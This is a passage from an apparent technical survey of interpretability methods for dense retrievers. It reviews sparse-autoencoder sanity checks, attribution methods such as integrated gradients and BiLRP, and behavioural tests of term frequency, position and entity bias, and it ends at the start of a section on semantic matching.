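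Experiments on language models show how much an SAE can achieve with little learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which every feature keeps a random direction and only the encoder learns when to activate it;
- a frozen encoder, in which random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only its threshold and direction are learned;
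- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAE on all four measures. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, when a language model used each feature's label to predict where the feature would activate, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe used a single feature to detect a concept. It scored 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of causal editing, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language spoken there. It explained 79 percent of the variance in the vectors, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary SAE.

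These directions are less random than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The two fully frozen versions did clearly worse, explaining about 60 percent of the variance and scoring roughly 0.6 on causal editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had labels that predicted their activations with more than 70 percent accuracy. Still, a dictionary of entirely random directions did fairly well on tests that people often cite as evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

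They also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions to check whether SAEs found the right ones. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common directions. These results are a reason for caution about the SimLM dictionary, which Park and colleagues trained with BatchTopK. However, the artificial features were independent, unlike concepts in real passages.

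In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary, training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features received label scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing about language, so the regularities behind these labels must come from the texts. The same could be true of the intruder test on SimLM. The 86 percent accuracy shows that the features group similar passages, but not that SimLM's training created the groups. Repeating the test on a randomly initialized SimLM would show how much the training contributed.

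### Do different dictionaries find the same features?

If sparse features were the units a retriever itself uses, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further.

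"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a dictionary is complete by inserting features from a larger dictionary into it and measuring the reconstruction error. Some features raised the error because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others lowered it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that the 768-feature dictionary lacked. To test whether features can be broken down, the paper trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Across the whole dictionary, such parts explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is only partial.

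Sparsity encourages features that combine concepts. A dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a single "blue square" feature, which is sparser but contains no new information. The choice of dictionary therefore changes how we explain a retriever's score, but not the score itself. For example, a query that activates "blue" shares a feature with a passage about a blue square in the small dictionary, but may share none in the large one.

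Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features if training starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the starting weights of an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and just 30 percent of the features recurred. TopK SAEs varied more than older types. *Latent Terms* reports averages over five starting points, but good average rankings don't show whether the five dictionaries contained the same features.

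#### Two replies from 2026

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each SAE feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they tended to lie in the same subspaces from run to run, even though the individual features changed. If this also holds for retrievers, erasing a subspace should be more reproducible than erasing a single labelled feature.

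The other reply, from Peng and colleagues, concerns embedding models directly. They found that about 70 percent of the directions in 4,096-feature dictionaries persist in every larger one. They argue that vectors are built from a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. As a control for similarity between the training texts, they also compared principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Across different training collections, 26 to 59 percent of the SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent of the principal components and usually none. Similar data alone therefore does not explain the agreement between SAEs.

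Their theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones should return once the dictionary is large enough. They saw this with a feature for words starting with "a", which small dictionaries captured well, medium-sized ones less well, and the largest ones well again. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result partly from too strict a limit on active features.

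This is the best evidence so far that SAE features reflect something stable in retrieval vectors. It weakens the case against canonical units but doesn't refute it, since about 30 percent of the directions in even the small dictionaries failed to persist. Stability is also weak evidence that the retriever uses a feature. A feature for words starting with "a" could appear in every dictionary because such words are common in the texts, and still have no influence on rankings.

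An average over features can also hide problems with the most important ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs on language models. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent features accounted for 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30 percent. Features with the largest share of activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. This is another reason to distrust IDF-weighted feature lists for retrievers, since they play down frequent features.

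### What transferred between medical datasets

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested whether features keep their meaning and usefulness on new texts. They trained SAEs on the passage and query vectors of three embedding models, including the 1,024-dimensional BGE-large. The training data came from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical passages with clinical questions. The loss combines reconstruction with the contrastive loss used to train retrievers, weighted by a constant λ and computed from the cosine between feature activations:

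$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$$

The second term uses CURE's relevance labels, so the SAE learns to rank as well as to reconstruct. At search time, the system ranks passages by the cosine between activations. The table gives nDCG@10 for BGE on a 100-point scale. The last row gives results for a network trained with both losses but without sparsity or an enlarged dictionary.

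| | CURE (training set) | NFCorpus | MIRIAD | Bioinformatics | Biology | Medical Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BGE | 53.1 | 38.2 | 77.2 | 27.0 | 12.7 | 27.8 |
| SAE, *k* = 64 | 57.1 | 31.9 | 68.8 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 22.7 |
| SAE, *k* = 256 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 73.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 | 29.1 |
| SAE, *k* = 256, reconstruction only | 53.1 | 36.6 | 75.9 | 28.6 | 10.2 | 27.9 |
| Non-sparse network | 60.2 | 36.8 | 75.3 | 26.9 | 10.3 | 28.6 |

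The gain on CURE comes from the relevance labels, not from sparsity. It vanishes without the contrastive term, and the non-sparse network gains nearly as much. Most of the gain does not transfer to the five new datasets. With *k* = 256, the SAE is slightly better than the original BGE on two of them and worse on three, and with *k* = 64 it is worse on all five. The SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model are also worse than the original model on all five.

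The descriptions of the features transferred better. The language model MedGemma wrote them from CURE texts and, in a separate step, used each one to predict whether its feature would be among the 20 strongest for a new text or inactive. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on the new datasets. For the coordinates of the original vectors, it was 0.21 on CURE and 0.05 to 0.20 on the new datasets. The non-sparse network also did worse than the SAE on every dataset. Sparsity therefore made the features easier to describe, although it did not improve the ranking. Five medical experts did much better than the language model. Their averaged ratings gave 27 of 30 correct predictions, but the features in their test came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

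Because the system ranks by the cosine between activations, a passage's score is the sum of the products for the features it shares with the query, with no cross terms. One query asks what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need. A passage about acne patients ranks fourth, and the passage with the answer ranks 23rd. The features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance contribute more to the acne passage's score, while the feature for infant health contributes more to the correct passage's score. This breakdown explains a failed search more completely than the shared features of SimLM could. But it explains the new ranker that Bouchacourt and Brison trained, not BGE, which may have ranked the two passages differently and for other reasons.

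### Training a retriever around its features

SPLARE, a retriever that Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, goes further and makes the features part of the ranking model. The researchers take an existing SAE for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, keep its weights fixed, and train the language model to reproduce a cross-encoder's relevance scores. For each query and passage, SPLARE records every feature's highest activation in the text, after a logarithm that dampens large values. It then scores the passage by the dot product of its activations with the query's. By default, it uses at most 40 features per query and 400 per passage.

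SPLARE and a SPLADE model trained the same way on the same language model both averaged 52.9 on English retrieval tasks. SPLARE was better on multilingual tasks (56.3 against 54.3) and worse on computer code (55.1 against 57.3). SAE features can therefore replace vocabulary words in a competitive retriever, and in SPLARE they affect the ranking by construction. But SPLARE is a sparse retriever, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary dense retriever computes relevance from such features.

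The SAE's feature labels need a separate control because they describe what activated each feature before retrieval training changed the vectors that the SAE receives. Formal and colleagues argue that freezing the SAE preserves the meaning of its features. In one of their examples, a Tamil query asks how many Indians died under British rule, and the matching passage concerns the Indian Army in the Second World War. Features for India, colonial powers and military casualties contribute to the score, as expected. But a feature labelled as contrasting traditional experiences with local accommodation contributes 7.5 percent, and one for corporate structure contributes 4.4 percent. Relabelling the features with texts that activate them in the trained retriever would show whether their meaning changed or the original labels were inaccurate.

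## Tracing a score to words, and testing the retriever with altered texts

A dense retriever's score depends on the words of the two texts it compares. Attribution methods divide the score among those words, while behavioural tests change the words and record how the score changes. Analyses of heads, probed directions and sparse features explain the score through the network's internals.

### Integrated gradients

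The simplest measure of a word's influence is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the word's input vector changes. But a network's output can level off as an input grows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

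Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x*′ that should carry no information. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. The attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For text, the inputs are the token vectors, and summing the attributions over a vector's coordinates gives one number per token.

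Completeness determines the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a score equals the weaker of two matches, whose strengths are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients credits the whole score to the first match, because strengthening the second would not change the score at any point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual values, gives each match half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

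The argument for using a straight-line path in integrated gradients is that it treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy the method's other axioms but may not satisfy this one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims but prove that other sets of axioms single out the method. A word's credit therefore depends on the chosen attribution rule as well as on the network.

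### Credit for pairs of words

For a fixed query, the score is an ordinary function of the passage, so integrated gradients can divide it among the passage's words. The result doesn't show which query words they matched. Suppose an encoder simply added up fixed word vectors. The score would then be the sum of the dot products of all word pairs. For the query "snowfall nyc" and the passage "snow in Manhattan", these might be:

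| | snow | in | Manhattan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snowfall | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| nyc | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

Integrated gradients on the passage, with a zero baseline, would give only the bottom row. That row gives 2.9 for "Manhattan", but only the individual cells show that most of it comes from the query word "nyc".

In a transformer, the words of a text affect each other's vectors, so such a table has to be derived. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, do this for dual encoders that use one network for both texts. They start from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output vector changes when one nudges each number in the input. Averaging it along the line from a reference input *r* to the text gives the integrated Jacobian *J*. The credit for a pair of input numbers,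 one from text *a* and one from text *b*, is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

Adding up these credits over the coordinates of each token gives one cell per pair of tokens. By completeness, multiplying *Jₐ* by *a* − *rₐ* gives the change in the encoder's output *e* between the reference and the text. The whole table therefore adds up to

$$\sum_{ij}A_{ij}=\big(e(a)-e(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(e(b)-e(r_b)\big)$$

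The table's total equals the retriever's score only if the reference terms sum to zero. For example, if the two texts have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) and both references have (0.5, 0.5), the score is 5 but the table's total is 2.

Möller and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model. Their reference is a sequence of padding tokens, the blanks that fill short inputs. They subtract its vector from every output, replace the cosine with a dot product and fine-tune the network again. On a sentence similarity benchmark, the best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 0.859 with the correct ratings, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. The drop is small, but the explanations apply to the adjusted model, not the one already in use.

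An approximate version needs no adjustment. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to CLIP models, which match images with text. However, the terms that the approximation omits can affect rankings. For a query *q* and a passage *p*, one of these terms is *e*(*r_q*)·*e*(*p*), which differs from passage to passage and so could change the order of two passages without appearing in the table.

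#### Few bright cells, many faint ones

In one example, Möller and colleagues' model scores two sentences about coffee at 0.82, and the table links "not … good" in one to "bad" in the other. The strongest cells in such tables are a poor summary of the score. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5 percent of cells added up to 77 percent of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 percent of the cells.

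A cell may also reflect more than the one word it is labelled with. For their best model, attributions to the vectors at layer 9 were accurate to about 0.005 with 50 steps along the line, but attributions to the earliest layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. The readable tables therefore attribute the score to vectors late in the network, where the vector at "good" may already contain information from "not".

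#### BiLRP

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, produce word-pair tables with a different rule, BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats one number of the output vector as an amount of credit and sends it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron *j* receives a share in proportion to its contribution *c* to the neurons *k* of the next layer:

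$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{i}c_{ik}}\,R_k$$

BiLRP does this for every coordinate of the output vector and for both texts, then multiplies the shares. If "snowfall" in the query receives 0.3 of one coordinate and "snow" in the passage receives 0.5, the pair gets 0.15 from that coordinate. With 768 coordinates, one pair of sentences needs 1,536 backward passes, which took about two minutes on the graphics card Vasileiou and Eberle used.

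BiLRP's rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants. It credits the words whose content a head moved, but not the comparison that made the head attend to them. This is a serious limitation for questions about term frequency, because the early heads 0.9 and 1.6 in TAS-B attend mostly from one copy of a word to another, and BiLRP would not explain why they do.

To test BiLRP against a known answer, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT model to output the number of nouns that two sentences share. The expected table therefore has credit only where a noun in one sentence is paired with the same noun in the other. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the expected table, compared with 0.67 for comparing the token vectors directly and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives. The test is useful but imperfect, because the network might predict the count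 partly by other means, and a correct explanation would then differ from the expected table.

They then applied BiLRP to models of sentence similarity. In plain BERT with average pooling, the largest positive contribution came from the separator markers at the ends of the two sentences, which have no meaning of their own. That contribution was much weaker in SBERT, a version trained to compare sentences. In biomedical texts, high scores from both models came mainly from identical words or close variants, such as "cancer" and "cancers". These were symmetric comparisons of single sentences, so the contributions could differ for a short query and a long passage.

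### Attributions before and after domain adaptation

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel and Kamps, 2025) applied integrated gradients to actual search. It compared a DistilBERT retriever trained on MS MARCO with versions adapted to FIQA (financial questions) and TREC-COVID (biomedical papers). The adaptation method, GPL, generates artificial queries for the new collection's passages and trains the retriever to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores. GPL raised nDCG@10 from 0.267 to 0.368 on FIQA and from 0.651 to 0.716 on TREC-COVID.

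Yüksel and Kamps replaced the query's tokens with padding while leaving the passage intact, then did the reverse. This gives the total attribution for each word in either text, but not the attribution for each pair of query and passage words. To explain a ranking, they added up each word's attributions over the 25 highest-ranked passages.

For a question about gold as a hedge against inflation, the unadapted model's ranking gave positive credit to "what", "is" and "french" and negative credit to "finance" and "financial". The adapted model emphasized "hedge" and "gold". Yüksel and Kamps conclude that adaptation shifts credit toward the vocabulary of the new field. But the comparison mixes two changes, because each model's total covers its own top 25 passages. A word can gain credit because the adapted model treats it differently or because more of the retrieved passages contain it. Scoring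 the same passages with both models would separate the two. Yüksel and Kamps also describe their analysis as qualitative and based on a small sample of queries.

Their result for titles has broader support. For each TREC-COVID query, they took a random relevant paper and added up the credit for the words in its title. The total was clearly negative in the unadapted model and positive in the adapted one. During GPL training, each document began with its title, while the MS MARCO passages had no titles. The adapted model may therefore have learned to favour either titles or the beginning of a text, as Yüksel and Kamps acknowledge. Moving the title to the end of the paper would help distinguish between these explanations.

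### The baseline and deletion tests

The negative credits also depend on the baseline. In the simple encoder that adds up word vectors, a passage word's credit is the query's dot product with that word minus the query's dot product with the padding token that replaces it in the baseline. Suppose the query's dot product is 3.3 with "snow" and 0.3 with "in". If it is 0 with padding, both words get positive credit. If it is 0.5 with padding, "snow" gets 2.8 and "in" gets −0.2, so "in" appears to count against the passage even though the passage and its score are the same.

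Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. A retriever's score for a passage of padding may be far from zero. If padding scores 70 and the passage scores 84, the attributions account only for the difference of 14. They help explain why the passage beats a blank text, whereas someone studying a ranking usually wants to know why it beats another passage.

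Researchers often check attributions by removing the words with the most credit and seeing whether the score falls further than when they remove random words. Vasileiou and Eberle ran the test in reverse, adding words to one text from most to least credited and measuring how quickly its vector approached that of the full text. BiLRP's order worked best across models and datasets. But they ranked each word by the sum of its pair scores, so the test supports the order of the words and not the scores of individual pairs.

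Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deleting part of an image may lower a network's output only because the network has never seen anything like the damaged input. They found no empirical test that could separate such artefacts from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method. In a retriever, deleting a word also shortens the passage and moves the later words forward. If a passage contains "snowfall" twice, deleting either copy may barely change the score even though the word is essential, so a small drop doesn't prove that the attribution was wrong.

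### Scoring pairs of texts

A behavioural test compares a retriever's scores for two passages that differ in one respect. If the scores differ, that one difference caused the change, so the test needs no rule for dividing credit among words. The same logic applies to the paired texts used for activation patching, before any patching begins.

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, turned this into a general framework. For each query and pair of passages, the effect is

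$$\text{eff}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } s(q,p_1)-s(q,p_2)>\delta\\-1&\text{if } s(q,p_1)-s(q,p_2)<-\delta\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The test result is the average over all pairs. If a model favours the first passage in six of ten pairs, the second in one, and neither in three, the result is +0.5. The threshold δ is the median score gap between neighbouring passages in the model's top ten, so the test ignores differences too small to affect most rankings.

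The published version, *ABNIRML* (2022), includes ANCE, a dense retriever based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The table shows results on the TREC 2019 passages. A positive number means the model favours the passage described in the first column over its counterpart.

| Passage | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant, same term frequencies | −0.03 | +0.45 |
| Higher term frequency, same length | +1.00 | +0.47 |
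| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.39 |

The first two rows compare different passages from the collection, which may differ in more than the property being tested. The +0.47 therefore means that ANCE tends to score passages with more query words higher, but the repetition itself may not be the cause. The last three rows compare a passage with an altered copy of itself, so any difference in score must come from the alteration. Word order clearly affects ANCE's scores, mostly through the order within sentences.

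MacAvaney and colleagues also trained the same BERT cross-encoder five times with different random seeds. Results on the test that removes stop words and punctuation ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, so a preference found in one trained model may not hold for another trained the same way.

### Short, early and literal matches

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used attribution to decide what to test. Its attribution tool, DecompX, splits each text's vector into one part per token, and the dot products between the two texts' parts form a table of token pairs. The researchers examined these tables for 60 failed searches and noted the apparent problems, including long documents (55 percent), missing answers (32 percent) and a preference for literal matches (18 percent). They blamed position in only two cases.

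Fayyaz and colleagues took Wikipedia articles for the tests from Re-DocRED, a dataset that marks facts and the sentences that state them. A fact such as a person's place of birth becomes the query "Where was James Paul Maher born?", and one evidence sentence contains both the name and the answer. They rearranged sentences to build 250 pairs for each test.

| Test | First passage | Second passage |
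|---|---|---|
| Answer | opens with the evidence sentence | opens with a sentence that has the name but no answer |
| Position | evidence at the start | evidence at the end |
| Literal match | same short form of the name as in the query | longer form of the name |
| Brevity | evidence sentence alone | evidence followed by the rest of the article |
| Repetition | evidence and two sentences with the name | evidence and two sentences without it |

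They report a paired *t*-statistic, the average score difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above 1.97 or below −1.97 is significant at the 5 percent level. The statistic measures how consistent a preference is, but it is a poor guide to how many ranks the preference moves a document.

The six retrievers, all BERT-sized, favoured the first passage in the position, literal, brevity and repetition tests. Brevity, literal matching and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. For literal matches, *t* was about 14 for a Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO and about 17 for Dragon+. In the answer test, two Dragon models clearly favoured the passage with the answer, while the original Contriever slightly favoured the one without it. Position had a strong effect even though Fayyaz and colleagues had attributed only two of 60 failures to it, so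 the tables were useful for choosing what to test but not for predicting the size of the effects.

The higher scores for shorter passages seem to conflict with ANCE's higher scores for passages with an extra irrelevant sentence. The two results come from different models, and one edit adds a single sentence while the other adds most of an article. Still, together they rule out a simple rule that longer passages score lower.

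The main result combines several of these effects in pairs of passages. One passage, the foil, gives the name twice, followed by a sentence that contains the name but not the answer. The other places the evidence sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. For example, the answer to a question about a video game's publisher appears in the middle of text about a town in Nigeria. The six retrievers scored the evidence passage higher than the foil in only 0.4 to 2.4 percent of pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a far larger retriever built on a language model, did so in 8.0 percent.

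A retriever could produce these numbers without ignoring answers. Suppose a passage vector is the average of its nine sentences' vectors, and the query's dot product is 0.9 with the evidence sentence and 0.1 with each of the others. The evidence passage then scores (0.9 + 8 × 0.1)/9 = 0.19, so it loses to a short passage about the right game that scores 0.7. It scores low because eight of its nine sentences are about something else. The answer test is better evidence of whether retrievers ignore answers because both of its passages stay on the subject.

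Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that averaging lets irrelevant text dilute the evidence, which would also explain the preference for brevity. Retrievers that pool at the start marker show the same preference, but in them the dilution would have to happen through attention. The test cannot show which attention heads are involved.

### Tests on retrievers built on language models

Newer retrievers have lost some of these weaknesses. Li and colleagues altered queries instead of passages, using misspellings, reordered words, synonyms, paraphrases and more natural phrasing. Retrievers built on language models were less affected by misspellings than BERT-style ones, and larger Qwen3 models tended to be more robust than smaller ones. Synonyms still caused problems for all types of model, and paraphrases did the most harm on datasets with short queries. This suggests that exact wording still affects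 the score, though some of the loss may be justified because a synonym can change what a query means.

The preference for early text has also persisted. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that varies the position of the relevant information separately from document length, finds it in most embedding models. The exception is NV-Embed-v2, which favours the end. In most models, the bias grows with document length.

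Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested where the preference comes from by changing the training data. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one third could answer. They kept a question only if three cross-encoders agreed on which third answered it. They then trained eight language models as retrievers on about 41,000 questions, four times each, once with the answers always at the beginning, once always in the middle, once always at the end, and once evenly spread.

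All eight models favoured the position their training had emphasized. The table shows how strongly the results depended on position, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the worst nDCG@10 to the best across positions. A model with 0.60 for early answers and 0.45 for late ones would get 0.25.

| Starting model | Beginning | Middle | End | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
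| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |

Spreading the answers evenly did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. For Qwen3-0.6B, average nDCG@10 was 0.655 with evenly spread answers and 0.546 with answers always at the beginning. The relevant text in MS MARCO is concentrated early in documents, which probably explains much of the bias in retrievers trained on it.

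This experiment identifies a cause in the training data, but the models must implement the learned preference in different ways. BERT adds a trained vector for each position to its input. ModernBERT builds relative position into its attention. TinyLlama-NoPE has no explicit position signal and can only get position from the fact that each token attends to the ones before it. All three learned to favour the beginning when the training data rewarded it, so at least three different computations could produce the same result in a paired test.

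## What the methods say about the same properties

Two methods can give consistent results about a retriever's behaviour without identifying the same mechanism. The methods rarely measured the same thing, so comparing their results requires checking what each one measured for each property. Patching results in the table are for TAS-B unless the cell lists another model.

| Property | Patching | Other methods | Same quantity? |
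|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency, word matching | Three or four heads raise the score when a query word is appended | Removing a BM25 direction hurts TCT-ColBERT most in layers 9 and 10; DPR's word lists contain most words shared by question and passage | No: one extra occurrence, a score over all shared words, and the presence of a word |
| Term importance | Only indirect: the selected queries had influential words | Probes read IDF from BERT's input vectors; removing term importance hurts TCT-ColBERT in layers 9 and 10 | No: IDF ignores relevance, while the removed weight depends on it |
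| Position | The heads' effect changes sign or fades when the word comes first | Most retrievers prefer early evidence; training data can change this | No: a single word and a whole sentence |
| Semantic matching | In a cross-encoder, related words act through the same heads as repeated ones | Removal has no substantial effect in TCT-ColBERT; SimLM finds passages that BM25 misses | No |
| Entities | Late heads carry gender differences in several retrievers | Removal hurts TCT-ColBERT at almost every layer; retrievers prefer a name's literal form | No: gender, entity type and exact name |
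| Question type | – | Removal hurts TCT-ColBERT around layers 10 and 11 | Only one method |

### Repeated words in TAS-B and BM25 in TCT-ColBERT

The methods can be compared most closely on word matching. In TAS-B, Chen and colleagues found early and middle attention heads that respond to an added query word, and saw the signal reach the start marker in layers 4 and 5. In TCT-ColBERT, Wallat and colleagues found that deleting the BM25 direction did the most damage in layers 9 and 10. Wallat and colleagues relate the two results, noting that both effects occur shortly before the end of the network.

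The depths match well. Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream at the start of each layer and counted from 0, so their layers 4 and 5 are 67 and 83 percent of the way through TAS-B. Layers 9 and 10 of TCT-ColBERT, which has 12 layers, are 75 and 83 percent of the way through.

However, the two results cannot reflect the same event. In TAS-B, the late change occurs because information moves to the start marker, the only position whose vector TAS-B keeps. TCT-ColBERT averages all token vectors, so the information does not have to move there. Something else must make layers 9 and 10 sensitive, perhaps just the ability of the remaining layers to amplify a disturbance.

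The experiments also differ in most other ways. Chen and colleagues added one occurrence of one word, while a BM25 score combines the counts and rarity of all shared words with passage length. They used artificial passages and the 100 queries that reacted most strongly, whereas Wallat and colleagues used unaltered passages and 43 ordinary queries. Chen and colleagues restored one head or one position in the passage and left the query unchanged, while Wallat and colleagues removed a direction from every token of both the query and the passage.

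The methods also measure different outcomes. Suppose a deletion lowers every passage's score for a query by two points. The order stays the same, so nDCG doesn't change, but a measure based on one passage's score would show a large effect. A change of only 0.1 in one passage's score can still change nDCG if it swaps two nearly tied passages. The two results are therefore compatible, but even if they had disagreed, neither would have refuted the other. A replication would run the appended-word pairs through TCT-ColBERT, or delete a direction for repetition from TAS-B and check whether the heads' effect disappears.

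Patching results for repeated words can also be hard to interpret on their own. When van Marken and Petcu appended a word five or more times, patching still had a positive effect only at the positions of the other query words. They conclude that TAS-B shifts its weight to those words and scores passages higher when they contain a greater variety of query words. But both passages in each pair contain the same other query words, so the experiment cannot test the effect of variety. It shows that adding another copy affects the score partly through the vectors of other words, which can change because they attend to the copies.

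### Term importance, position and entities

Wallat and colleagues measured a word's importance with the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight:

$$\text{RSJ}=\log\frac{P(t\mid R)\,\big(1-P(t\mid \bar R)\big)}{\big(1-P(t\mid R)\big)\,P(t\mid \bar R)}$$

Here *P*(*t* | *R*) is the share of relevant passages that contain the word *t*, and *P*(*t* | *R̄*) is its share among the other passages. If 60 percent of the relevant passages and 10 percent of the others contain a word, its weight is log 13.5, or 2.6. A word that is equally common in both groups gets 0, even if it is rare and so has a high IDF. The IDF that probes recover from BERT's input vectors is therefore a different property from the one that mattered in TCT-ColBERT, although the two are often correlated.

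Patching in TAS-B did not separate a word's importance from its frequency in a passage, because the selected queries favoured rare words. The heads may respond to any repeated word or mainly to important ones. Appending rare and common words to the same passages and comparing each head's effect on the raw score would help show which.

Behavioural tests of different kinds suggest that retrievers favour relevant text near the start of a passage. Chen and colleagues moved an added query word through passages for five queries, and the average score fell as the word approached the end. Paired tests on other retrievers found the same preference for evidence sentences. The patching results do not explain this preference, since the heads that helped with an appended word did not help with a prepended one.

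Chen and colleagues suggest that TAS-B learned to favour the start of a text because MS MARCO texts begin with their titles. Yüksel and Kamps say the MS MARCO passages have no titles, which would rule out this explanation. A more likely cause is the position of the answers in the training data, which Yu and colleagues showed can create such a preference.

Studies of entities have used similar terms for different properties. Wallat and colleagues deleted information about entity type, such as whether a word names a person or a place. The word lists and literal-match tests examine whether a vector preserves a particular name. Deleting type information reveals little about this, because a retriever could encode that "Michael Jack" is a person and still fail to distinguish him from other people.

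Wallat and colleagues left the passages unaltered in the question-type experiment, so its result concerns only the query. At the last layer, altering the passages too would make no difference, because deleting a direction from one vector is enough to remove that direction's contribution to the dot product. In earlier layers, the effect shows that the query encoder's later computation is sensitive to the deletion, but it doesn't show how passages represent the matching answer type.

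### The conflict over semantic matching

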